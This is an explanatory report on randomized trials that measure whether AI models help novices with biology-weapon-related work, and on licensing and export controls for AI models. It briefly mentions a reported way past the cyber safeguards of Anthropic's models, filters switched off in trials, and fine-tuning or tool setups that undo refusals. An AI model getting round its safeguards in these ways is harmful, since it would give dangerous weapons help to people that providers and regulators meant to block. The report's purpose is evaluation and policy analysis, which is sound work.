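How much AI adds to the risk from biological weapons depends heavily on whether it helps people with practical work. Researchers test this by giving one group of volunteers an AI model and comparing their results with those of a group without one. So far AI has helped novices a great deal with problems on a screen and much less, if at all, with laboratory work. Nearly all the evidence concerns biology, and the only large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025.

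### How an uplift trial works

Participants in an uplift trial stand in for a type of attacker, most often a novice with no laboratory experience. The organisers randomly assign them to a treatment group, which may use a language model and the internet, or a control group, which may use only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in results is more likely to come from the model than from talent or enthusiasm. Both groups attempt the same task, and ideally the scorers do not know who had the model.

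The difference between the groups is called the uplift, and it can be zero or negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

Organisers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a proxy task, which is harmless work that calls for similar skills. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) sets out criteria for a good proxy, based on a pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The task must be safe even when a novice makes mistakes, and it should resemble something an attacker would have to do. It should also be so hard that few people in the control group succeed, because AI cannot raise the success rate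 on a task that everyone can already finish.

A proxy can also be a written exercise, such as an attack plan that experts grade. Written exercises cost less, but they measure what people can describe, not what they can carry out. The first studies used written exercises. In 2023 a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used chatbots to identify possible pandemic pathogens within an hour, but there was no control group. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI tested 100 people in 2024 and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild gain in accuracy over the internet alone, too small to distinguish from chance.

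RAND, an American research institute, compared attack plans from teams with and without a language model in the same period. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 15 teams' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were. The models in both studies date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

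### The 2025 laboratory trial

The fullest evidence on practical work comes from a trial by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organisers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines.

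Together, the tasks modelled reverse genetics, in which scientists produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Participants also had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately and determine a quantity of RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions.

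Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person could easily arise by chance.

The result surprised most specialists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 77 people had predicted: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

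| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists know the work best, but their forecasts were the furthest from the result, perhaps because people who do something every day forget how hard it is for beginners. The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent once they knew the result.

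The trial does not rule out an effect of AI, and with only nine successes in all, it could easily have missed one. Hong and colleagues had chosen its size on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have detected the change only about 36 per cent of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a very hard task, which leaves plenty of room for AI to help, but the groups are hard to compare when almost nobody finishes.

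Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that on a typical task people with AI succeed about 1.4 times as often as people without it, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which means no effect, and lower values, which mean that AI makes success less likely. A very large effect, such as a fivefold one, is unlikely given this interval. Because the researchers designed this analysis after the trial, it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The estimate also applies to a single task, not to producing a virus from start to finish.

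AI helped most clearly with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps and compared how many people in each group reached each step. The share was larger in the AI group for 21 of the 22. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, so the number of people who finished may understate how much AI could help a group willing to take longer. But the remaining steps may be the ones where AI helps least.

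Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial was easier than real life in some ways. The organisers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project or hide what they were doing. It was also harder in some ways, because the rules forbade participants from taking longer than eight weeks, studying at home or asking a knowledgeable friend, all of which an attacker could do.

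### A pilot at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues had earlier tried a similar experiment with ten employees of the Los Alamos laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five could use only the internet. They had to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a common procedure that takes about three days.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour in about a quarter of such trials. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the control group, but its account of the individual attempts adds up to two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the effect of AI even harder to judge.

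The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. Early sessions used a version of ChatGPT with voice and vision features, which kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model seemed to solve that problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should focus more on how AI helps or hinders people and less on statistical significance. That is sensible for a trial with ten people, but a government deciding whether a model is dangerous will still want to know how large the effect is.

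### Tests at a computer

Results on computer-based tasks are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and exercises relevant to security. The study came mainly from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also outscored specialists on three of the four sets for which the researchers had specialists' results.

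The comparison with specialists somewhat favors the novices, because the specialists had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The figure of 4.16 is also based on fewer people than it may seem. Ten participants did the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed rather than random order. The other 47 did programming tasks, usually one each. Some participants had tested language models before and may have been better at using them than an ordinary novice. These weaknesses make the exact figure uncertain, but even the bottom of the interval is a large effect.

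One of the eight sets was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that specialists averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, and novices with AI scored 28 per cent. Models working alone scored higher than both groups. Chan and colleagues give the leading model's score as 43.8 per cent when the test first appeared, and the latest models in the Hindustan Times article scored between 55 and 61 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone also outscored novices with AI elsewhere in their study, and concluded that the participants were not using the models as effectively as they could.

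People have long objected that such tests measure knowledge, when the real difficulty may be getting materials and equipment. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced an earlier set of questions on dangerous knowledge, gives two main replies. Automation and outsourcing may remove some of the other difficulties, and some kinds of knowledge can help a person get around them. These are reasonable grounds for running the tests, but they don't provide a way to calculate from a test score how many people could do the work.

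Newer tests are moving closer to practical laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test with 100 routine tasks. An AI agent has to interpret raw data of the kind laboratories produce every day, including failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A good score would suggest that a model can diagnose a failed experiment from the data, but a novice would still have to produce the data and act on the diagnosis.

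### Why results on screen and at the bench differ

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) argued that AI might do little for manual skills such as pipetting, but could supply undocumented tweaks to a procedure and combine expertise that normally belongs to several people. The paper suggested that the head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme might have succeeded with an AI assistant. Active Site's results give this idea little support, because much better models did not get most novices through the core tasks, although the trial included only novices and the programme head was a trained scientist.

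The trial's details fit the tacit-knowledge explanation less well than its headline result does. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA depends more on choosing the right pieces and materials, which a model can in principle work out, but the models often gave wrong answers on this task. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

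In November 2026 SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so missing tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice and correctly answer some of the DNA assembly questions that the 2025 models got wrong.

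Better models should help novices more if wrong answers held them back in the trial, but would change little if the main obstacle was a lack of practical skill. The trial contains some evidence for both explanations, since the participants with AI still relied heavily on videos, which show a technique instead of describing it. The new analysis strengthens the case that wrong answers were the obstacle, but it only checked the advice and did not test whether novices would do better in the laboratory with corrected advice.

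*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written by SecureBio staff with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, goes further. It argues that inexperience is a poor safeguard because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The trial's results on cell growth partly support this view. Its low completion rate supports the opposing view, since someone can learn each skill and still fail to get the whole sequence to work. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, similarly says in the Hindustan Times article that making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping.

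Some of the gap also comes from differences in who asks the questions. Specialists write the test questions in precise technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice in the laboratory may not know which facts matter, what to ask next, or that an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues think this may explain why trained researchers in other studies have worked well with AI systems while the participants in their own study struggled. If so, a trial with novices could miss the people AI helps most. Neither of the laboratory trials described here included anyone with substantial laboratory training.

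### What developers have found and decided

Developers run their own trials to decide whether a new model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4 asked people to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. The trial was small, since Zhang and colleagues report that earlier studies of this type had 8 to 10 participants. They add that the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic wrote that even the best plan from a similar trial with an earlier model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in reality.

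In results Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they planned a catastrophic biological scenario with AI, and 0.37 with only the internet. None of the plans seemed fully workable. In its June 2026 safety document for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached the company's separate threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

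Since 2025, OpenAI has rated its leading models "High" in biology, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological threat. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that its models gave such help, though it had not shown that they did. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues do not claim that AI has already enabled novices to make weapons. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which must either act early on what may be weak evidence or wait for stronger evidence and risk acting too late.

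Outsiders have checked rather little of this. The table shows where the main results came from and who has examined them.

| Result | Who produced it | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial, 2025 | Active Site, with funding from Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Design registered in advance; SecureBio and RAND reanalysed the conversations |
| Computer-based tasks, 2026 | Mainly Scale AI and SecureBio | No repetition by another team yet |
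| Anthropic's planning trials | Anthropic | Conclusions published, but not all the methods |
| OpenAI's "High" rating | OpenAI | A precautionary judgement, so there is no single result to repeat |

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and found that published accounts often omit important methods for safety reasons. They give Anthropic's account as an example. Three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews will probably never be published because of commercial or security concerns. This secrecy is partly justified, since a detailed account of a successful plan would itself be dangerous, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell a careful trial from a careless one. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that set standard reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests and found that no developer's report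 on a single model met them all.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which is independent of the AI developers, reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write scientific protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. This confirms that the information is available but does not show how many people could follow it.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

For the other classes of weapon, the main published trial comes from Amazon. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked there or at the consultancy Nemesys Insights, asked non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that would cause at least 100 casualties. One group had a model from the start, another had only public tools such as a search engine, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Specialists then graded the plans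 without knowing which group had written each one.

This design separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one. Specialists sometimes rated the model's instructions as highly as an expert teacher's, but radiological attacks were the only type for which Gupta and colleagues confirmed an improvement in the plans that was both statistically significant and large enough to matter. They tested the model before its release, and Amazon used the results to decide on safeguards, so the findings do not measure what customers can get from it.

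Even the radiological finding is weaker evidence of danger than it seems, because someone with a better plan still needs a radioactive source, although the plan might help them choose where to look. The nuclear exercise covered only obtaining material and moving it across a border, so it could not have shown that AI helps with bomb design.

Neither laboratory trial included any chemistry beyond what biologists use. This gap matters because, of Aum's chemical and biological weapons, only the chemical ones killed anyone. A proxy trial in chemistry would be possible, since chemists also have harmless procedures that require skills similar to those needed to make weapons.

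### Disputes over method

The most obvious weakness is sample size. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Trials with a handful of people can show how someone uses a model but cannot measure a moderate effect. Adding participants does not solve every problem, because few of the 153 people in Active Site's trial completed the core tasks.

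Volunteers also differ from attackers. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Their attendance was good, averaging 37 of 39 sessions, but Aum's members worked on their weapons for years because they believed in what they were doing. An attacker with that kind of commitment might learn much more from a model. But he would also have to work in secret and without a well-stocked laboratory, so it isn't obvious whether he would gain more or less from a model than the volunteers did.

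Another dispute is whether participants had enough training in using AI. Everyone in Active Site's trial had four hours of it, yet 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture, even though models can help diagnose a problem from one. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI, published the reflections of one of the trial's senior authors, who thinks that participants may have been slow to learn what the models could do. If so, the trial understates what a skilled user could achieve. More practice may help, but the participants who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and neither were those who uploaded the most pictures.

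Comparing AI users with people who have only the internet measures how much AI in general adds. That baseline is getting harder to maintain because search engines now build AI into their results, and four people in Active Site's internet group admitted to occasional help from AI anyway. Comparing a new model with an older one measures how much the release adds to what attackers already have. Reflection AI did this in a small planning trial for its open-weight model Beam, reported in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Both comparisons are necessary because a developer could find no increase over the previous model at each release, even if several releases together had added a lot compared with the internet alone.

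Researchers also disagree about how much uplift would be too much. Measuring uplift as a ratio can mislead. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000 on one task and from 20 to 40 per cent on another. The first effect is fourfold and the second twofold, but among 1,000 people the first produces 3 extra successes and the second 200. Gupta and colleagues want developers to fix the criteria before a trial starts, which would stop them from choosing a convenient definition afterwards. They also require statistical significance, but a small trial will rarely confirm an effect, so a developer could pass the test by recruiting too few people.

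Parry and colleagues approached the threshold differently, by asking their forecasters how a given trial result would change their estimates of real-world risk. If a new trial found that 25 per cent of people with AI completed the core tasks, against 5 per cent without it, the median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore roughly double the estimated risk. These estimates are the opinions of people who had just misjudged a trial, but they at least connect a laboratory result to the harm that governments care about.

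The hardest problem may be that the models tested are out of date by the time a trial ends, because careful trials take longer than the gap between releases. Four new leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running. The METR post says that the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, and that skilled staff were scarcer than money. It proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests that developers run on each new model are still informative.

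No laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early November 2026, though Reflection AI was beginning one. The United Kingdom had just set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The forecasters expected that if Active Site's trial were repeated with 2026 models, 7 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, rising to 11 per cent by 2030. These predictions may be too low, because they were made before the analysis by SecureBio and RAND, which found that newer models gave better advice.

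The METR post proposes periodic trials only if the decision to release a model can be reversed, as it can for hosted models but not for open-weight ones.

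## Licensing the release, export and use of AI models

Developers cannot recall published weights, so any decision about an open-weight model has to come before release. Governments already require a licence, or permission obtained in advance, for some other dangerous activities, such as running a nuclear plant or exporting sensitive machinery.

A licence for AI could cover the release of a model, the transfer of its weights to another country, or the use of abilities that the provider normally blocks.

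| | Releasing a model | Sending weights abroad | Using dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The developer | Whoever holds the weights, usually the developer | The user or the user's employer |
| What triggers the duty | The computing power used in training, or a worrying test result | A foreign recipient | A need for help that the provider refuses to ordinary customers |
| What someone checks | Test results and safeguards | The destination, the recipient and its security | Identity, employer and purpose |
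| Who enforces it | A regulator | An export control office | Mostly the provider |
| How a terrorist could still get the capability | A model from another country, or one below the threshold | Published weights, theft, or a recipient at home | A false identity, an insider, or an open-weight model |

### Release: laws that ask for disclosure

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computational operations. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act exempts providers of open models from some paperwork, unless the model is classified as posing systemic risk.

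A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Companies that sign it must assess four risks for every such model, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. They send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, but they decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable and do not have to wait for approval. The Commission can later require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the provider. Withdrawing an open-weight model would not affect copies already in use.

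California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and, when they deploy a new model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law excludes information that anyone can already find elsewhere in much the same form, so, roughly as in uplift trials, a model's help is compared with what other sources already provide.

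SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the violations are failing to publish, failing to report, making false statements, or breaking the company's own framework. A company that has promised to withhold a model with certain abilities can therefore be penalized for releasing it, but the company decides what to promise.

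New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's disclosure law. The original ban was much closer to a licence condition. The act will require developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315, and a developer that sells across the country may have to follow several such laws at once.

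Neither the European nor the Californian law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Zhang similarly writes that, on these weapons and on cyberattacks, governments have mostly required transparency and left the technical measures to companies. Disclosure can still help, because it gives regulators and outside experts information they can question and makes it riskier for a company to ignore its own test results. But it does not prevent a developer from honestly disclosing a dangerous capability and then releasing it.

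A licensing law would need a test that a model could pass. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. He did not expect investment to solve the problem in the foreseeable future. A regulator that demanded proof of safety would therefore have to refuse nearly every capable model. If it settled for tests that found no danger, it would sometimes approve a dangerous model.

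This is a serious difficulty, but it does not rule out licensing. A regulator could grant limited permission, for example by allowing a company to offer a model as a hosted service first and to publish the weights only after some months of use had turned up nothing alarming. Companies have similar voluntary policies, which Zhang describes as nested "if-then" commitments. If a model crosses one threshold, the company may restrict it to verified users, and if it crosses a higher one, the company may withhold it entirely. Few of these commitments have been tested in practice, and nobody knows whether companies would keep them under commercial pressure.

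### The dispute over open release

A release licence would matter most for open-weight models, where it also meets the strongest resistance. The US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, made one of the fuller official cases for openness in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule that otherwise restricted AI. The bureau wrote that small research groups use open weights to study model safety and work on defences, and that small companies use them for purposes that need expertise the leading developers lack, such as translation software. Governments and independent researchers can also examine an open model directly and find its dangers. By contrast, the bureau wrote, only the developer, those who negotiate access with it and anyone who steals it can take full advantage of a closed model.

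Zhang adds that open release spreads power more widely. Under a strict licence, a few companies and the governments they answer to would decide who could use the most capable systems and for what. Researchers in poorer countries would be affected first, because they are less likely to have the money for hosted services or the contacts to negotiate special access.

The opposing argument is that a developer gives up control of a model by releasing it. This loss matters more when the model could help someone build a weapon that kills thousands than it does for ordinary misuse, because a developer that learns of its mistake from an attack can do nothing to prevent the next one.

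The counterargument that open models also help defenders is weak for weapons of mass destruction, and Zhang doubts that it will hold even in computer security. An attacker there needs to succeed only once, while a defender must cover every weakness. He cites early polling in which experts leaned towards expecting attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term.

A licence would also cost money, which favours large firms. A leading company could easily afford a laboratory trial like Active Site's, but a university group could not. California places the heaviest duties on companies with large revenues. This protects small firms, but it also exempts academic groups with no sales from those duties, and some of the biological models that cause most concern come from such groups. It would be fairer for a public laboratory to run the expensive tests free of charge, though developers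 would still face the delay.

The bureau concluded in January 2025 that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks "for now". At the time, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It promised to keep monitoring the risks and to consider action if they grew. Zhang notes that official bodies in the United States and Britain have acknowledged that restricting open release is one of the strongest safeguards available, but that no clear procedure exists for doing so.

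Most of the benefits the bureau listed do not depend on the abilities that help with weapons. A translation company, for example, does not need a model that can troubleshoot work on a virus. The case for open release therefore looks strong for nearly all models but weak for one that measurably helps people produce a biological or chemical weapon. Vaccine researchers are an exception because they need some of those abilities, and giving them special access to a hosted model may be the best available compromise.

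### The American export licence for model weights

In January 2025 the United States went further than any release law and put the weights of some models on its control list. The rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the destination. Officials would presume approval for exports to 18 listed partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and presume refusal for exports anywhere else. Companies based in the United States or a listed partner could export without a licence if they took specified security measures. The rule also applied to models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

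The bureau was concerned about terrorists as well as rival states. It gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtained an advanced model's weights and so gained permanent access to all the model's capabilities. Officials feared that a single diversion could put the weights beyond any control.

Two exemptions limited what the rule could do about terrorism. The first covered published weights, so a developer who needed a licence to send a model's weights to a company in Kenya could post them publicly without one. The second covered published models that somebody had trained further, using up to at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations, one-fifth of the rule's threshold. The bureau wanted to protect useful adaptations, and could hardly have dropped this exemption without policing thousands of harmless projects. But the exemption allowed far more training than anyone would need to change what a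 model refuses to do.

The other exemption covered any closed model less capable than the best open one, since there would be no reason to steal it. The control on each model was therefore temporary. If open-weight models trail by about four months, as recent estimates suggest, a newly finished closed model would have needed an export licence for roughly four months, until a more capable open model appeared. The bureau accepted this and said it aimed for a staged spread that would give governments time to understand each generation of models before the weights became widely available.

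The rule also sorted recipients mainly by country, which suits competition between states better than keeping models from terrorists. Aum Shinrikyo was a legally recognised organisation in Japan, one of the rule's listed partners. In practice, no developer would have given it valuable model weights, and it would have found the security conditions hard to meet. The commercial secrecy of closed models would have done more to stop Aum than the rule's sorting by country.

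The threshold of 10²⁶ operations rested on the reasonable generalisation that, with a given design, a model trained with more computing power usually performs better. The bureau called it a proxy and said that it would consider better measures. The proxy is practical because a developer knows the figure before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it becomes less accurate as methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations this year would take about 3 × 10²⁵ next year and fall below the threshold. The number of operations is also a poor guide to what a model has learned, which matters a great deal for biology.

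Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the new administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would be rescinded. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave three reasons in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025): the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new regulation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The bureau's reasons did not include any doubt that stolen weights could help someone build a weapon. The third reason resembles a recurring objection in the history of resolution 1540, in which states outside the supplier groups resented lists that others had drawn up.

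The announcement did not itself repeal the rule. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the rule remained in the federal code but that officials declined to enforce it. GAO held that this non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the earlier rule on 19 November 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the entry for model weights has been removed from the control list. The new rule controls computing power by requiring exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China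 or certain other countries. The limit equals the combined rating of 2,500 chips that each score 4,800 on the American scale of processing performance, which is high enough for a chip to be controlled.

That limit could slow a company that wants to train a leading model, but it would not hinder a terrorist group that wants to run an existing one, because the group would need far fewer chips and is unlikely to be a company based in China. Although the bureau mentions more effective weapons of mass destruction among its concerns, its rule targets states and large firms. At the end of 2026, the United States has no general licence requirement for exporting model weights, open or closed.

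### Treating a conversation as an export

By design, the 2025 rule required a licence only for the weights of the most advanced American models. Foreign customers could use the models through an app or a programming interface without one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department dropped this distinction between weights and hosted access for one company.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on the models' ability to attack computer systems. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models.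 It said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and disabled the models for everyone.

Two weeks later a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for the more capable model, Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted all the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

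The episode concerned cyberattacks, but the legal power could extend to weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that American law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials have used such "is-informed" letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The department can also use these letters to address a danger that no control list covers, which is useful when a new model turns out to have an unexpected ability in chemistry or biology.

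It is doubtful that the power covers hosted access. The letter to Anthropic relied on one provision about emerging technologies and another about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown notes that the department told industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

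Even if officials had clear authority, nationality would be a poor test. A provider often does not know its customers' citizenship, which is why Anthropic shut everyone out, and a home-grown extremist would pass the test. Just Security also criticises the secrecy of such letters, since other companies cannot learn from a private order what to fix. As a more orderly alternative, Mayer Brown suggests that officials could publish a temporary entry on the control list, applying to every developer, once they know which technical features worry them.

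The order nevertheless showed that a government can stop access to a hosted model within hours and use the interruption to obtain better security. The June events also made it harder to distinguish voluntary review from compulsory review. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to work with the government on releasing advanced models. On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step. The developer might not have felt free to refuse, having just seen a competitor lose its products for two weeks.

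### Verified users in biology

Licensing the user avoids some of these problems, because it leaves a model available for ordinary purposes and restricts only the help that could contribute to a weapon. The United States similarly requires anyone who wants to work with certain dangerous pathogens in a laboratory to get approval from a federal programme, which includes a security check.

An AI provider can do something similar. By default, its model declines detailed questions on subjects such as how to alter a virus. A researcher who needs that help applies for wider access and gives evidence of identity, employer and project. If the provider is satisfied, it relaxes some filters for that account, ideally for the stated purpose only, and keeps a record of the use. It can withdraw the access at any time.

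The trusted partners of June 2026 are an example from computer security. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure in the United States. Such organisations are fairly few and easy to identify. Legitimate users are harder to identify in biology, because people with good reasons to ask about pathogens work in thousands of universities, hospitals and small companies around the world. A provider in California can check a well-known institute in minutes, but it may be unable to assess a regional hospital in a country whose language the provider's staff do not read. If it refuses whoever it cannot check, access will go to wealthy and well-known institutions, and the laboratories nearest to many outbreaks will get the least help.

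Governments could reduce that unfairness by vouching for their own institutions. Many already license laboratories, and a provider could accept proof of such a licence instead of making its own judgement. Some governments would abuse the privilege or sell it, so providers would still need to refuse doubtful cases.

The larger weakness is that verification admits people with scientific training, who could make the most use of a model's help. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 were sent by a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. Someone in his position would have passed any check of identity and employer. Chan and colleagues note more generally that insiders can get round verification and monitoring, which makes safeguards on the model less effective. Providers therefore need to watch verified accounts more closely than ordinary ones, although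 they will be tempted to leave trusted customers alone.

Verification works better against outsiders, because a group would risk being refused or reported to the police each time it tried to recruit or deceive someone with a suitable job.

A licence based on testing a model by itself might miss what a customer could build by connecting it to other software. Chan and colleagues describe how a system that lets a model plan its work and use other tools can do more than the model alone, and can sometimes provide help that the model would refuse. The provider would need to test the combinations of model and tools that its verified users run, or at least require those users to describe their set-up.

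### Biological models and the data behind them

Specialised biological models fall outside most of the schemes above because they are small by the standards of language models. ESM3, the protein model discussed earlier, took roughly 10²⁴ operations to train, according to its developers. That is a hundredth of the Californian threshold and a tenth of the European one. A regulator that looked only at computing power would review chat assistants but miss ESM3.

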